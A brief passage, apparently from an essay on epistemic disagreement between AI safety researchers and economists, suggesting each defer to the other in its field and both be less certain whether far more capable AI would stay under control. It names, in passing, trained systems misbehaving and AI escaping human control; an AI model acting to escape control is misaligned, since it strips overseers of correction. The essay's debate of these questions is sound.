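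The two sides can still test each other's judgement on smaller questions, like the cruxes in the 2023 collaboration. Safety researchers would often do well to defer to economists on adoption, and economists should usually defer to safety researchers on how trained systems misbehave. Neither group has a comparable record on whether AI far more capable than people would stay under control, so a conciliatory account gives both reason to be less certain about that.
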